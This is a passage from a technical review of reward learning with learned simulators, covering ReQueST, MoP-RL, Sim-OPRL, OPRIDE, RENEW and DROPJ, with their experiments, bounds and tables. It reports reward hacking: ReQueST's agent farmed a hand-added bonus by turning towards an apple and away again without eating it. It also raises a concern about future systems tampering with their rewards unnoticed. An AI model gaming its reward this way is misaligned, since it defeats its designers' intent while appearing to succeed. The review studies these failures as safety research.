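This calculation assumes that the original recordings cover everything all ten tasks require and that every task needs as many sketches as the first. With more than 16 tasks, the sketches for each task would cost more than its share of the simulator. Rahtz and colleagues did not try any of this. They instead trained six simulators, one for each size of each version.

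Cabi and colleagues provide better evidence that recordings can be reused, although they reused them without a simulator. They stored more than 400 hours of robot experience from many tasks, trained a reward model for each new task on a limited number of sketches, and used it to score the whole archive. Old data from other tasks was essential, since a robot trained only on recordings of lifting failed every lifting test, while one trained on the full archive succeeded in 80% of the standard ones. But the number of episodes sketched ranged from 585 for lifting a cloth to 1,201 for stacking blocks, and each new task began with someone steering the robot through fresh demonstrations, which would add to every column of the table.

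Hafner and colleagues have since shown that a single learned simulator can support several tasks if the agent receives an extra input specifying which one to pursue. Their simulator also learned mostly from video without recorded actions, and needed only a small amount of video with actions. Where suitable footage already exists, this could remove much of the 160 hours. However, their recordings already included rewards, so their experiment had no step equivalent to sketching rewards.

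### Fewer falls and fewer apples

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error in the arena itself. R2D2 received the true rewards, 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall.

| Cliff-edge arenas | ReQueST | R2D2 | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten per episode, out of 3 | About 2 | 3 | About 1 |
| Falls | 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2 in training | More than 900 in training, even in the best case | In about half of the test episodes |

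All of ReQueST's falls during training happened because contractors made mistakes while recording trajectories. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and suggest that paying contractors to be careful could bring the number close to zero.

A factor of 3 to 20 is a big improvement over ordinary trial and error, but R2D2 is a fairly weak baseline for safety. When it fell, it lost 1 point and the chance to eat the remaining apples, and it failed to learn the task when the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10. Rahtz and colleagues say a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning, using limits learned from people, would be invaluable, but they didn't run one. The evaluation was otherwise fairly thorough, with 15 runs of 100 episodes for each arena. But all the runs used reward models trained on the same sketches, so they don't show how much the results depend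 on who drew them.

In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 barely performed the task. It learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode and outweighed any reward from apples. Only ReQueST could do the task. Its reward came from a model of what people had sketched, so moving the blocks did not increase it. ReQueST still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

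Rahtz and colleagues also tested Rohin Shah's objection that a simulator trained only on safe behaviour won't teach an agent about danger. They removed every recording with an unsafe state, trained new simulators, collected new sketches of clips from those simulators, and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, probably because the safe recordings still contained near misses and contractors drew −10 when the agent was only close to the edge.

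### What the sketches added

The same process worked badly with sparse labels, and the agent ate barely one apple per episode. Contractors marked moments as "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" when it was near a hazard and "neutral" otherwise. Eating is visible only as an apple disappearing between frames, so this reward model received five frames at a time.

The problem was that only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories people had to judge showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had only about 10 examples of the behavior it was supposed to encourage. A sketch also makes use of the other 490, because the curve rises when the agent walks towards an apple. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that sparse labels also make the second round harder, because a small change to the actions that has no effect on the predicted reward gives the search no direction to follow. A person playing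 in the simulator could have eaten an apple in every clip.

The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 sketches, which is less than four hours of work at the stated pace. Those 250 sketches might contain everything the reward model needs, or something else, such as the blurry simulator, might have held the agent back. By contrast, the simulator's prediction errors shrank smoothly as the researchers trained it on more recordings, up to 100,000.

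The 250 sketches were sampled from both rounds, so the plateau doesn't show which round was more useful. No baseline replaced the 200 optimised trajectories with 200 more random ones. The experiment therefore shows that people can judge synthesised trajectories, but not how many judgements the synthesis saved.

### Walking through the simulator

The researchers also acted in the simulator themselves to check their models. They started it from a recorded view, controlled it from the keyboard and could try actions the recordings might have missed, such as walking backwards off the cliff. To check a reward model, they overlaid a graph of its predictions on the picture as they moved. They could walk up to an apple and see whether the predicted reward rose steadily, or stand at the closed gate and see whether the model responded to the apple behind it.

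The same tool helped to explain failures. If the agent stopped just short of an apple, a researcher could start the simulator from that position and take the last few steps by hand. The researcher would then see either that the predicted reward did not rise or that the simulated apple fell apart on the way. The researchers could also replay the action sequences that the controller had considered and rejected. In one case, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. One of its rejected plans had led to the apple, but the reward model had predicted no reward for it.

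Rahtz and colleagues used these walks as a check, not as training data, whereas DROPJ, the method of Kazantzidis and colleagues, trains on human play. The closest they came to training on the walks was when they tried to make a high-quality test set by walking straight up to apples in the simulator and carefully sketching the results. They gave up because they would have had to do this for all six arenas, though they later thought it was probably the most principled solution.

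The researchers held back some of the contractors' sketches and measured the reward model's average error on them, known as the test loss. A low test loss did not reliably lead to a good agent, so they wanted a better test set.

One cause was that the sketched clips, which came from random or optimised actions, covered a different mix of views from the one the agent encounters in the arena. The controller makes this worse because it selects action sequences with high predicted reward. Suppose the reward model badly overrates 1% of sequences, which hardly affects an average. The controller compares 128 sequences every time it plans. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is overrated is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or about 72%. When one is, the controller is likely to pick it.

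Research on language models has run into the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks test reward models on existing pairs of answers, while in training they score new answers from the model being trained, so a good benchmark score may mean little. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on one such benchmark was negatively correlated with how much the language models improved. *RewardBench 2* (2025), from the team behind that benchmark, found that scores strongly predicted results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers. ReQueST's controller similarly picks the best of 128 imagined walks, so a fixed test set might work for ReQueST if its clips resembled those walks.

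The second cause was inconsistent feedback. Contractors had trouble judging distances in blurry pictures, so the same distance could get different heights in different sketches, and the agent was very sensitive to exact values.

Interactive probing gave the researchers the clearest signal, but they couldn't walk around by hand for each of dozens of candidate models. In the end, they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. Someone who uses ReQueST because trial runs are dangerous can't do this. ReQueST's count of unsafe events in training includes only contractors' mistakes, so it omits those runs, though R2D2's settings also came from repeated trials.

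### The hand-written bonus

The agent was sensitive to exact reward values because of a rule the researchers added by hand. The sketches reward being close to an apple, so the best strategy would be to stand next to one forever. To get the agent to eat the apple, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The predicted reward roughly follows this pattern when an apple vanishes from right in front of the agent.

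The bonus is huge compared with the sketched reward. The controller plans 100 steps ahead and multiplies each step's reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. If predictions stay within the sketched range, a perfect view of an apple at every step is worth at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.99^k = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63.$$

A single bonus in the first 45 steps is worth more than that. But the agent gets no bonus for eating an apple if the reward model's prediction peaks at 0.69. The agent also found a way to collect the bonus without eating anything. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the prediction dropped, then turned back and did it again. The reward model had learned to recognise apples from people's judgements, but the agent hacked the bonus, the only part of the reward that nobody had judged.

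Rahtz and colleagues concluded that they should have thought harder at the start about using a reward model that takes only one frame at a time as input. Such a model can't detect that an agent has eaten an apple, because that requires knowing from an earlier frame that the apple was there.

The bonus also prevented them from using a good solution to inconsistent sketches. Cabi and colleagues had noticed that annotators agree on which moments of a video are better but not on the overall scale. They therefore trained mainly on the order of frames within a video. If a person drew frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 higher than frame $x_t$, the loss was

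$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\ \hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x_q) + 0.1\},$$

which reaches zero once the model rates $x_q$ at least 0.1 above $x_t$. One person might draw the two frames at 0.3 and 0.6, and another at 0.5 and 0.9. Both sketches then teach the same lesson, whereas a model that has to match the heights gets contradictory targets. But a model that only learns the order has no particular reason to cross 0.7 at the right distance from an apple. Cabi and colleagues needed a fixed point on the scale too, to mark success, and had annotators draw successful frames inside a green band at the top.

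### Simulator quality, computing time and the people involved

Rahtz and colleagues blame most of the agent's failures on the simulator. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks weren't visible in the first frame, the simulator generated them in arbitrary places, so in those arenas the researchers only started the agent where it was likely to see them. More recordings would help somewhat, but even a simulator trained on 100,000 of them had these problems, so the researchers suspected its design.

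Later designs support that suspicion. Hafner and colleagues found that small errors in fine detail build up when a simulator generates a long video frame by frame, and they reduced the problem by changing what the network predicts at each step. Repeating the apple experiment with a current simulator would probably give people clearer clips to sketch, and might remove much of the disagreement about distances.

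Each simulator took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors, whereas a reward model took about an hour on one. The finished agent was also too slow to be useful for a robot that has to react, though its speed was acceptable for an experiment. With 50 machines working in parallel, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to run, or roughly 50 seconds for each of the episode's 18 plans.

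The work was also unpleasant. Contractors did a monotonous task for hours, and in one round of feedback they reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged. Rahtz and colleagues recommend good pay, free breaks and many people doing short sessions. Splitting up the work like this is possible when anyone can do it, but few people can safely fly a helicopter. For aerobatics, careful exploration also wouldn't be enough, because the simulator would have to learn from recordings of the manoeuvres themselves.

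ReQueST also requires people to recognise danger. A cliff edge is obvious, and contractors knew from their instructions to avoid the red blocks. Rahtz and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for present tasks but worry about future systems that tamper with their rewards in ways no person would notice. A contractor who saw a clip of such tampering would draw an ordinary curve, and the reward model would learn to treat the behaviour as safe.

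## MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL, in which policies generate the trajectories to compare

ReQueST uses a gradient search to build trajectories specially for labelling. But an agent that plans inside a learned simulator already produces plenty of trajectories, because it tries out many futures before picking one. MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL collect preferences between pairs of these simulated trajectories, known as rollouts. MoP-RL gets its rollouts from a planner, while Sim-OPRL gets them from a handful of policies, which are rules for choosing an action in any state.

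### Planning with the cross-entropy method

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) presents MoP-RL, a method for robots that have to adapt to different users. The robot first moves around without a task reward, and a network learns from the recordings to predict how each action changes the state. Random movement is enough for a simple maze. In harder tasks, the robot earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which it detects using random network distillation. In this technique, one network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the states the robot has visited. A large error means the robot has seldom visited similar states.

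To choose an action, MoP-RL uses the cross-entropy method, which despite its name is a search procedure and not a loss. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a population of action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Play each one forward in the simulator and add up the predicted rewards, plus the bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals, called the elites.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the elites and draw the next population from it.

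Suppose a car must choose a single steering angle and the first population is −20, −5, 4, 12 and 25 degrees. If 4 and 12 score best, the next population is drawn from a distribution centred on 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. After the last round, the robot executes the first action of the average elite sequence and plans again from its new state.

The queries are a by-product of this search. At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some rollouts from every round, taking elites from the last round and non-elites from the earlier ones. It includes the earlier rounds because rollouts from the last round alone would often be too similar for a person to compare. The last round's rollouts are useful because, like ReQueST's reward-maximising queries, they show what the agent is about to do.

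From this pool, MoP-RL picks the pairs with the highest information gain about the reward function $r$:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The gain is high when the networks confidently predict different answers. For an ensemble, it equals the average divergence from the mean prediction described for ReQueST, applied to a preference instead of a label, so it too misses any error that all the networks share.

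Liu and colleagues point out that ReQueST needs a label for every state in a trajectory, while MoP-RL needs one answer per pair. They also say that ReQueST plans with its learned reward only after learning is over, which is true of how its agent acts in the environment, but three of its four acquisition functions use the current reward model from the start. The more important difference for safety is that MoP-RL's agent executes its plans in the real environment while the reward model is only partly trained, whereas ReQueST's agent doesn't act until the labelling has finished.

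### What MoP-RL saved

The experiments compare MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a preference-learning method that learns by trial and error in the environment, without a learned simulator. A program supplied every preference without error and skipped pairs whose true rewards were too close together. The table counts episodes in the environment itself, which in these tests was also a computer simulation.

| Task and number of preferences | Method | Episodes before reward learning | Episodes during it | Result |
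|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with known coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze seen as images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions with the environment. This holds for the image maze, but for the other two tasks only if you exclude the episodes used to train the simulator. With those included, MoP-RL used 1,030 episodes in the simple maze, compared with PEBBLE's 350. In the itch task it used 2,508, compared with PEBBLE's 250, but achieved a better reward.

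They respond that one simulator can serve many users. If each user of the simple maze needed as many episodes as the first, $n$ users would take $1{,}000 + 30n$ episodes with MoP-RL. PEBBLE would take $150 + 200n$, assuming it could reuse its own reward-free exploration. Both methods would take 1,150 episodes for five users, and MoP-RL would take fewer for six or more.

A few demonstrations also helped MoP-RL. It can train a policy to imitate them, run that policy in the simulator with increasing amounts of random noise, and assume that noisier rollouts are worse. This produces ranked pairs without asking anyone to compare them. With two demonstrations, the simple maze took 18 episodes of reward learning instead of 30. With ten, successes in the image maze rose from 4 to 11 of the 16 test episodes (25% to 68.8%). MoP-RL also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 5,000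 episodes to learn the simulator. It was not compared with PEBBLE on this task.

These results don't show that MoP-RL saves human effort on queries, because both methods received the same number of preferences in every task and the experiments don't compare the pairs it chose with random pairs from the same pool. The measured benefit is that MoP-RL needs fewer episodes during reward learning, which probably comes more from planning in a simulator than from the choice of questions.

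### Optimism about rewards and pessimism about dynamics

MoP-RL has no safeguard against asking people to compare rollouts that the simulator has predicted inaccurately. Its bonus for unfamiliar states even steers the planner towards states for which the simulator has little training data. The published algorithm also doesn't retrain the simulator on what the robot encounters later.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with Sim-OPRL. The setting is stricter because the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment before deployment. The paper's example is intensive care, where doctors could compare two courses of treatment but an algorithm can't experiment on patients.

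Sim-OPRL combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about transitions, which are the steps from one state to the next. The algorithm seeks out outcomes when it is unclear whether a person would like them, because the person's answer can resolve that uncertainty. But it avoids actions when it is unclear whether they would lead to those outcomes, because a preference between two clips doesn't reveal whether either clip is realistic.

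In practice, Sim-OPRL trains five simulators on different random samples of the recordings. Its measure of transition uncertainty is the largest disagreement between any two of them,

$$u_T(s,a) = R_{\max} \cdot \max_{i,j} \big\lVert T_i(\cdot \mid s,a) - T_j(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1,$$

where $T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives simulator $i$'s probabilities for the next state, the double bars add up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward.

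It also keeps five reward models $R_1, \dots, R_5$. For each one, it finds the policy that would be best if that reward model were right, after a penalty for transition uncertainty:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_i(s_t,a_t) - \lambda_T\, u_T(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

These policies form the candidate set. Any of them might turn out to be the one to deploy, so a question that separates them is worth asking. Sim-OPRL simulates ten rollouts of each candidate and looks for two rollouts from different policies that maximise

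$$u_P(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \max_{i,j}\big|P_{R_i}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - P_{R_j}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)\big|,$$

the largest gap between two reward models' predictions of the person's answer. Pace and colleagues call the two policies behind this pair the most exploratory. The person compares the two rollouts, the reward models train on the answer, and the algorithm computes a new candidate set. Once the budget of questions is spent, the final policy maximises the average predicted reward minus penalties for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions.

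### A ford that nobody has driven through

An invented example shows what the penalty does. A delivery robot can reach a house by a road, a dirt track or a ford across a stream. The recordings cover the road and the track well, but no recorded robot entered the water. For simplicity, the robot has only two simulators. One gives a 90% chance of crossing the ford and the other 10%, for an average of 50%.

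All four reward models assign the road a total of 3 and getting stuck a value of 0. They assign the track either 2 or 4 and a successful crossing either 0 or 10, with one model for each combination. With $R_{\max} = 10$, the disagreement about the ford is $10 \times (0.8 + 0.8) = 16$, and at $\lambda_T = 0.5$ the penalty is 8.

| Route | Expected reward | Penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
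| Road | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Track | 2 or 4 | 0 | 2 or 4 |
| Ford | 0 or 5 | 8 | −8 or −3 |

Without the penalty, the ford is the best route under the two reward models that score a crossing highly, so it joins the candidate set. The reward models then disagree most about the comparison between the track and a successful crossing. One gives a 98% chance that the person will choose the track, and another gives almost 0%.

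With the penalty, the ford isn't the best route under any reward model, so it never becomes a candidate. The remaining comparison is between the road and the track, and the predictions for the road are 73% and 27%. That is a gap of 46 percentage points, compared with 98 without the penalty.

Asking the person to compare the track with the road is still more useful. If the person prefers the crossing, the robot learns that crossings are valuable but gets no new information about whether it would get across. The cautious final policy will avoid the ford whatever the answer, and the answer gives almost no information about whether the track is worth 2 or 4. By contrast, if the person prefers the track to the road, the chance that the track is worth 4 rises from 50% to 73%. The track's expected reward rises from 3 to about 3.5, so the robot takes it.

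Whether the ford is excluded depends on $\lambda_T$, which the user has to choose. In this example, the ford would become a candidate again if $\lambda_T$ were below 0.125. Pace and colleagues used 0.5 in their two smallest environments and 1 in their medical one. Pessimism can also rule out a good route, since the ford may be passable and the fastest way to the house. The robot could find that out from new recordings, but not from more preferences of this kind.

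### How many preferences the theory requires

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can be in the real environment than the best possible policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \underbrace{H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o}\log\frac{H\,\mathcal N_T}{\delta}}}_{\text{transition error } \epsilon_T} \;+\; \underbrace{2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p}\log\frac{\mathcal N_R}{\delta}}}_{\text{reward error}}.$$

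$V$ is a policy's expected total reward, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, and $N_p$ is the number of preferences. $\mathcal N_T$ measures how many meaningfully different simulators the algorithm has to choose between, and $\mathcal N_R$ measures the same for reward models. $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants.

The bound depends on data coverage through $C_T$, which compares the simulator's error along the best policy's path with its error on the recordings. $C_T$ can't exceed the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a situation to how often the recordings do. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio for that situation is 10. Since the error shrinks with the square root of $N_o$, making up for a tenfold increase in $C_T$ takes roughly a hundred times as many recordings.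 If the best policy depends on something that never appears in the recordings, $C_T$ can be infinite, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve and $x$ is the reward gap between two trajectories. For a gap of $x$, $1/\sigma'(x)$ equals $2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}$, which is about 5 for a gap of 1 and about 150 for a gap of 5. Wide gaps make $\kappa$ large because the person almost always chooses the far better trajectory, so their answers barely reveal how much better it is.

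For a target shortfall $\epsilon$, the number of preferences grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}.$$

Suppose the aim is to get within 20 points of the best policy. With a perfect simulator the denominator is 400, but if simulator errors account for 10 of those points it is 100, so the person has to answer four times as many questions. As $\epsilon_T$ approaches 20, the number of questions grows without limit. Better recordings therefore reduce the number of questions the person has to answer. Pace and colleagues note that $\epsilon_T$ isn't a strict lower limit on the gap, because errors in the simulator and the reward model occasionally cancel out by chance.

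Their paper compares Sim-OPRL with OPRL, a method by Shin, Dragan and Brown in which people judge pairs of trajectories taken directly from the recordings. In OPRL's bound, the reward error has an additional factor, $\alpha C_R$. $C_R$ is large when the recordings contain few trajectories that help to judge the best policy. $\alpha$ is 1 for pairs drawn at random and may be smaller for pairs on which the reward models disagree. Sim-OPRL avoids $C_R$ because it can simulate the relevant trajectories, but it still depends on the recordings through $C_T$.

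A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method needs fewer answers in any particular case. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can represent the true dynamics and rewards and can find the best-fitting models exactly. Five neural networks and a hand-set penalty only approximate this.

### Sim-OPRL against pairs from the recordings

Pace and colleagues counted how many preferences each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows PbOP, which has an advantage over the other two methods because it tries out its policies in the actual environment.

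| Environment | OPRL, choosing uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a problem with five states | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Treatment of sepsis | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Random pairs from the recordings did worse still, needing 32, 105, 92 and 108 preferences in the first four environments.

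The Star problem was built to show the advantage of simulation. Every recorded trajectory in it passes through a state with a negative reward, so the reward model learns about that state only slowly from comparisons of recordings. A simulator can join parts of different recordings into a path that avoids the state, and the person can then compare that path with one that passes through it. In the three middle environments, simulation reduced the number of answers needed by a smaller amount, 12 to 21 answers, or between 23% and 30%.

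The sepsis result matters most in practice, because Sim-OPRL needed 417 fewer answers there. If a doctor took a minute to compare two patient histories of 20 steps each, that would mean about seven hours less work.

But no doctor took part, and all the preferences came from each environment's scripted reward, which for sepsis was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died. The patients were also simulated, by a program with 1,440 possible states. The 10,000 recorded episodes were unusually good data because they came from a nearly optimal treatment policy with 10% random noise. As in ReQueST's experiments, a program can also score unrealistic rollouts that a doctor might refuse to compare. Synthetic histories do have a practical advantage in hospitals, since experts could judge them without seeing any real patient's records.

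On HalfCheetah, using better recordings reduced the number of preferences needed about as much as using the better method did. With recordings of random movement, switching from OPRL's uncertain pairs to Sim-OPRL reduced the number from 71 to 50. Keeping OPRL but switching to recordings that included expert behaviour reduced it from 71 to 45, and making both changes reduced it to 30. With random recordings and the number of preferences fixed at 30, the two methods scored about the same, at 47 and 49.

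Pace and colleagues tested the separate parts of Sim-OPRL only on the Star problem. Performance fell when they removed pessimism from the rollouts or from the final policy, and when they compared any two candidate policies instead of the two most exploratory. These results support the reasoning behind the method, but the Star problem is very small.

Sim-OPRL has to find new policies before each round of questions, which causes the same kind of waiting that Kazantzidis and colleagues criticize in ReQueST. Asking in batches reduces the waiting. The sepsis experiment used batches of 100, so 225 preferences would mean two or three rounds. The Star experiment used batches of 4, and Sim-OPRL reached its target after about one batch on average. The answers there had little chance to guide later questions, so most of Sim-OPRL's advantage must have come from the simulated trajectories themselves.

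### Later work: returning to the recordings or repairing the simulator

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, start from a similar theory, with candidate policies chosen pessimistically and a query about the pair that reveals the most disagreement. Their practical algorithm doesn't simulate anything, however. It picks pairs from the recordings using value functions, networks that predict the total reward still to come. It trains one value function $V_i$ for each reward model and chooses the pair that maximises

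$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

This favours pairs for which the choice of reward model makes a large difference to long-term results, and ignores disagreements with no such consequences.

With ten preferences per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL. Some of that gap comes from another change, which makes the final policy more short-sighted where its value estimates are uncertain. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects on seven tasks by keeping that change in place and varying how the pairs were chosen. Training with random pairs gave an average score of 58, pairs on which the reward models disagreed gave 57, and OPRIDE's pairs, chosen for disagreement about long-term value, gave 83.

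Scores on such benchmarks don't always depend on the answers, though. On an object-pushing task, an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE and 10.6 for OPRL. An agent that learns from recordings tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which is sometimes enough to score well. Yang and colleagues also didn't include Sim-OPRL in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much a simulator adds once the questions focus on policies.

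*RENEW* (2026) instead uses preferences to repair the unreliable parts of a simulator. People judge which prediction is more accurate rather than which outcome is better. For the ford, someone who knows the stream could say whether a robot would get across or stall, which would reduce the uncertainty that Sim-OPRL can only avoid.

*RENEW* reports that 1,600 labels reduced the prediction errors and uncertainty of simulators already trained on recordings. Training a simulator from preferences alone was far less practical. In simple games, 1,000 labels produced recognisable but incorrect predictions, and a close match took a million. The labels in those games came from a program that measured which prediction was closer to the true next state. A person would have to judge that by eye, and could do so only in situations they understand well enough to spot the simulator's errors.

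## DROPJ, in which a person drives inside the learned simulator

ReQueST, MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL use an algorithm to produce the behaviour that people judge, but in DROPJ a person produces it by driving in the learned simulator for a few minutes before any judging starts. DROPJ is short for "Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications". The dream world is the learned simulator, "one-shot" means that all the driving happens in one go, and a justification is a reason a person gives for a preference.

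Kazantzidis and colleagues published their full study of DROPJ in July 2026, after a shorter conference version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues). The idea of asking people for reasons comes from the earlier *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), in which a person compared pairs of actions while the agent was learning and could add a safety warning. In DROPJ, people give feedback on recorded clips instead, so nobody has to supervise a running agent.

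### Ten short drives and 500 questions

The team began by playing 600 games of Car Racing, each 1,000 steps long, and deliberately drove unsafely in some of them. They then trained a simulator of Ha and Schmidhuber's type on these recordings, which took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. They stopped at 600 games because more recordings no longer made the simulator noticeably more accurate.

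Next, a person used the arrow keys to play ten games inside the simulator, each about 30 seconds long, for a total of 5 minutes. The driver explored freely and also visited unsafe places on purpose. At every step the program saved the image code, the simulator's memory of the drive and the driver's action, since the reward model takes all three as input.

The program then cut 500 pairs of 20-step segments from these drives, uniformly at random. The pairs contain 20,000 steps in total and the drives only 10,000, so each step appeared twice on average. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that other ways of sampling segments brought no significant advantage in their initial tests, but give no figures. A driver who seeks out trouble may leave little for a selection rule to improve, so this result is weak evidence about active learning on less eventful footage.

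For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If both are safe, the person also says which is better, or that they are equal. Otherwise the program fills in the preference. The person can skip a pair when the simulator's images make no sense, or when any answer would mislead, as when one car is driving onto the grass and the other is driving off it.

Finally, MPC drives the car in the original game. The controller compares 15 action sequences of 15 steps each, executes four steps of the best one and plans again. The sequences are simple manoeuvres, such as turning left for ten steps and then going straight for five. The conference version shows one planning step in which going straight scored 0.54 with light acceleration and 0.63 with twice as much. Keeping the wheel fully turned for all 15 steps scored between −1.37 and −1.55. The best sequence, at 0.80, turned right for one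 step and then went straight.

### What a label asks of the reward model

The person's reason affects training only through $\mu$, the label in the cross-entropy loss. Ordinarily, $\mu = 1$ when the person prefers the first clip, but DROPJ replaces that 1 with a weight that depends on the reason. The team usually used $w_s = 1$ for safety and a default weight of $w_{def} = 0.75$ for every other reason.

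| First clip | Second clip | Person's preference | $\mu$ | Reward gap that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 | As large as possible |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 | As negative as possible |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the slope of the loss, which is $P - \mu$, where $P$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip. The slope is zero when $P = \mu$, and under the Bradley-Terry formula that happens at a reward gap of

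$$\Delta^* = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For example, a person might compare two safe clips, the first of a car taking a bend well and the second of a car barely moving. If the person prefers the first, $\mu$ is 0.75 and the best gap in total reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, which averages 0.055 per step over 20 steps. If the reward model already scores the first clip 3 points higher, it predicts $P = 0.95$, and training on this answer will shrink the gap.

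If the second car drives onto the grass, $\mu$ is 1, so the formula divides by zero and no finite gap fits perfectly. The loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Training keeps widening the gap, more and more slowly, until it stops for some other reason.

The weights therefore limit how much higher one safe drive can score than another, but not how much higher a safe drive can score than an unsafe one. Suppose training ends with a gap of about 1.1 between safe drives and 5 between safe and unsafe ones. A plan that is faster but crosses the grass gains about 1 point for speed and loses about 5 for the grass, so the controller rejects it. If both weights were 1, both gaps could grow to 5, and the controller might take the shortcut across the grass.

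### A theorem about gradients

Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications put safe behaviour ahead of other objectives. Their proof assumes $w_s > w_{def} > 0.5$, where $w_s$ is the safety label and $w_{def}$ is the default label, and compares the slopes of the training loss. When the model is unsure ($P = 0.5$), a safety label of 1 gives a slope of size 0.5, and a default label of 0.75 gives 0.25. Training therefore adjusts the model more strongly to fit the safety answers.

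The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove that the car will drive safely. Which label pushes harder depends on the prediction. At $P = 0.9$, the slope is 0.10 for the safety label and 0.15 for the default label, so the default label pushes harder. The two slopes are equal at $P = 0.875$. The total push also depends on how many labels of each kind there are, and a driver who rarely left the road would produce few safety labels.

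Pairs in which both clips are unsafe are a more serious problem. They are included among the safety answers in the proof, but their label is 0.5, so they have no effect when $P = 0.5$. If one car touches the kerb for one step and another drives across the grass for twenty, the pair gets the same label as two equally good safe drives. The model may still learn from other pairs that more grass is worse, but these answers train it to score both clips equally. This matters when the car is sliding and every plan the controller considers leaves the road.

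The proof also covers only the reward model. The car's behavior depends on the simulator and the controller too, and an inaccurate simulator can make a dangerous plan look safe.

In the conference version, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained models with 16 combinations of weights on 500 queries. The table shows how many of every 1,000 steps were on grass or kerb, with the return in brackets. The return adds 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracts 1 for each step on grass or kerb.

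| Default weight | Safety weight 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 475 (446) | 214 (1,082) | 131 (1,272) | 2 (1,986) |
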